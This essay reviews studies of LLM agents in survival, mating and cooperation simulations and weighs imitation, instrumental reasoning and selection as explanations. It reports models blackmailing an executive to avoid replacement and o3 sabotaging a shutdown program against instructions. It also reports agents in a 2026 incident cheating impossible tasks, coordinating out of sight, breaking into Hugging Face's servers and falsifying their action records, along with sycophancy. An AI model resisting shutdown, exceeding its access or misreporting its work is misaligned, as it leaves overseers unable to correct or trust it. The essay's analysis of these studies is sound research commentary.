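Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents on a small grid where they could gather food, trade, train or fight. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose every agent's actions. Each turn, an agent used up an amount of food called its upkeep, and it died if it ran out. With an upkeep of 2, the agents made 76 attacks in one run of 60 turns and 85 in another.

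Pasichnyk then kept the upkeep at 2 but made the agents compete for mates. Eight could propose reproduction, and the other eight could accept or refuse. In 40 turns the agents made 17 attempts to reproduce, had three offspring and never attacked anyone. The lack of attacks is unlikely to be luck, because attacks made up about 12% of actions in the first survival run, and at that rate the mating run would have had dozens of attacks.

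However, the mating run also had a smaller grid and extra actions, and Pasichnyk ran it only once. An attack used a token, and reproduction required several, so agents had a practical reason not to fight. According to the paper's abstract, all agents survive this kind of competition, but only 12 of 19 survived in the reported results.

Selection can't explain the lack of attacks. The offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' strength, speed and other attributes, but the same language model made every individual's decisions, so a tendency to fight or to court could not become more common. Competition for mates often makes real animals, such as stags, more violent. Pasichnyk compares the model's training data to "genetic memory", which amounts to the imitation explanation.

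In the survival runs, raising the upkeep from 2 to 7 cut the number of attacks from 76 to 19, mostly because the agents died sooner. Attacks still made up about 9% of their actions, so the drop is not evidence that hardship made them more peaceful. Moderate hardship did seem to increase trade, with 29 trades at an upkeep of 5 and between 8 and 16 at the other levels, but most levels had only one run.

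*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) compared eight models in a harsher test, which put two agents side by side with very little energy and no food. Either agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

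The researchers then added a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. These percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's behaviour may have changed because the game framing switched off a genuine survival instinct. But energy had the same value in both versions, and an instinct that one sentence can switch off is not much like an animal's. Imitation explains the sensitivity to wording better, and they too trace the behaviour to human writing. Still, we couldn't have predicted the direction of the change from imitation alone, since people often kill each other in games.

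In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, though it always complied when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the refusals to self-preservation. But the instructions warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die, and those three models got only about half as far as they did on the safe path. An agent whose only goal was to get the treasure might also have refused, because dying would prevent it from fetching the treasure.

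An AI agent's assigned goal can influence its behavior more than the threat of death. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) deducted energy from agents for every fragment of text they generated, including their reasoning. Writing 2,000 fragments used 60 units of energy for the smallest models and 90 for the largest, while a correct answer to a quiz question added between 200 and 800. An agent that ran out of energy stopped until another agent donated some.

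Hansen and colleagues told five small open models to stay active. When the researchers also told each agent to maximise the group's total energy, agents began donating to revive others, and some shut down as a result. When each agent had to maximise its own energy, some gave the others self-serving advice, but they rarely chose outright sabotage even when the researchers made it easy. An evolved drive to survive would not usually give way to one line of instructions. As far as anyone knows, the agents had no such drive, only two instructions that sometimes conflicted.

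### When strategies can spread

None of these simulations tests the selection explanation, because no behaviour in them could spread by leaving more copies. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes one that does. Twelve agents took turns donating, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how recipients had recently treated others, so generous agents could benefit from their reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors.

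Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of the five groups that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five that used GPT-4o. The starting level seems to have mattered, since the three Claude groups where cooperation rose gave away at least 50% of their resources on average in the first generation, while the other two gave 44% and 47%.

Selection was only part of the cause. It favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new agents often changed the strategies they read, and these changes tended to make Claude's agents more generous and GPT-4o's less so. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the redesign term. Vallinder and Hughes call their evidence about these changes anecdotal, and they did not measure the effect of the changes separately from that of selection.

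A similar experiment with newer models suggests that selection need not favour aggression. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simulation then repeatedly copied one of 12 agents, with better odds for higher scorers, and deleted another at random. It stopped when all 12 had the same attitude.

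When runs started with four agents of each kind, cooperation won most often for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In the harshest condition, eight of the 12 agents started as aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. Aggression would have won 67% of those runs by chance. It did no better than that for nine of the 12 combinations, and its highest rate was 77%.

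Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies produced a more worrying result. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggression's share of wins rose from 2% to 23% when the three attitudes started equal. The models had written the aggressive strategies on request, so the experiment shows how well aggression competes once someone has asked for it, but gives little evidence of how often it would arise otherwise.

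In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), selection favoured a much more ruthless player. The paper's tournaments also used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the language models chose each move themselves, and the best-scoring types of player got more copies in the next phase. Under the tournaments' scoring, tit-for-tat can withstand competition from players that always refuse to cooperate only if a match has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round.

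When each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both cooperated more than 85% of the time, and both survived. When the chance was only 25%, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of moves and grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% and died out. Selection had not produced either style of play. Gemini was told the chance that the match would end and often mentioned it when explaining its moves, so instrumental reasoning is a good explanation for its switch. Selection then determined which model had more copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once.

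Other studies have models play without copying the winners, and two of them suggest limits to how well models imitate people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared models with people in repeated dilemmas on a network, and found that the models resembled people as groups but not as individuals. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found that models tend to be too forgiving when they judge reputations to reliably prevent exploitation, so they may have absorbed too little of the human readiness to hold a grudge.

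### Shutdown and blackmail

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published tests of 16 models in a fictional company. Each model handled the company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The blackmail nearly disappeared when the model faced no replacement and its goal did not conflict with the company's.

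Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested shutdown more directly. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the resistance disappeared. But in Palisade's larger study, with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the resistance, but probably not all of it.

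Selection among copies is a poor explanation for any of this, since nobody has shown that earlier models left more successors because they resisted shutdown. Palisade suggested that training may have rewarded o3 for getting around obstacles more than for following instructions. A model trained that way would treat the shutdown program like any other obstacle, whether or not it had a goal of staying on. The blackmail looks more like instrumental reasoning, because models often wrote that a threat would stop the replacement, though they might have learned to write that from thrillers.

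### Deception or continuing a story?

Some researchers call such behaviour deception or scheming, meaning that a model misleads people to reach a goal of its own. Others think the model is continuing a story, and that blackmail is an obvious next event when the same inbox reveals an affair and a plan to replace the model.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role, so it can produce deceptive text without intending to deceive. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers often read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controlled tests, and Summerfield's team saw the same faults in work on AI.

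Lynch and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, that a model blackmails because it recognises a test and plays along. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't rule out that the model was writing a story, because a character in a story would also treat the situation as real.

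A better test would keep the story the same but change what the threat could achieve. Suppose the email says that the replacement has already happened and nobody can reverse it. A model that still threatens the executive probably isn't reasoning about its survival, though it might have another goal, such as revenge in the role it is playing. The executive faces much the same threat whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A developer might use different training text if the model is acting out a bad story, or a different task if it is pursuing a bad goal.

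### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting on real computers. OpenAI had started running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a target program by itself. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software.

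METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated in this way and about 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. But METR concluded that their main aim was to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. They could already generate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

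The agents divided up the work, shared tools, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This resembles the self-sacrifice of worker ants, though some of the agents had little to lose. They had seen their answers too early and believed they would fail anyway, and recruiters used this as an argument when they asked for volunteers. Helping also did not leave the helper with more copies of itself, so kin selection does not explain the behavior.

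Instrumental reasoning explains much of the attack, since agents joined because the research might help them pass. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which could come from human writing about teamwork or from training in helpfulness. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, so training may also have strengthened the habit of sharing tricks, if doing so raised their scores. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed.

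The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but not out of hostility to the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They did this to fool the scorer. The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so the harm didn't come from failing to understand what people wanted.

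At least one agent refused to take part, calling the activity malicious in a passage quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Researchers would learn more about prevention by finding out why it reasoned differently than from further comparisons with ants, but they would need good access. One commenter on the investigation's page criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms, which let the company remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says it noted every important removal in the report.

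### Selection by users

Users can shape AI systems through training or through selection among copies, and the two are easy to confuse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. This is an example of the first process, because the flattery was a habit rewarded in training.

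Users can also affect which models last. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers, and it also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints. This is a small example of selection with inheritance, because GPT-4o stayed in use longer thanks to users' fondness for it, and its successor acquired some of the warmth they missed.

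It was still domestication, because OpenAI decided which models to run, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But the episode shows that a company can find it hard to switch off a model people love, even if the model does nothing to resist and has no wish to survive.

Selection by users could favour worse traits than warmth if users copy whatever works best for them individually. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates this with three recent language models in three games that pit private gain against the common good. The simulated users see how well others' agents do and copy the most successful set-ups. Large groups ended up mostly selfish and badly off in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching,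 and the GPT-4o campaign suggests loyalty can be strong.

The closest thing to AI going feral may be a kind of chatbot persona that Adele Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* in September 2025. Some people, mostly users of GPT-4o, came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot. With its encouragement, they posted manifestos and prompts online that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar persona.

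These prompts could meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, people copy them, and prompts whose wording leads more readers to pass them on will spread further, although nobody is breeding them for that purpose. Chain letters evolved in much the same way, without having any desires. Lopez's word "parasitic" fits if the persona spreads at its user's expense, for example by drawing him away from his family.

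But similar personas could also appear independently, because millions of people were talking to the same model, trained on the same science fiction and mystical writing. To show that selection was responsible, someone would have to trace which prompts came from which and check whether the ones that spread made people more likely to share them. The personas also need a model to run on, and a prompt that worked only on GPT-4o had few places left to run after OpenAI retired that model.
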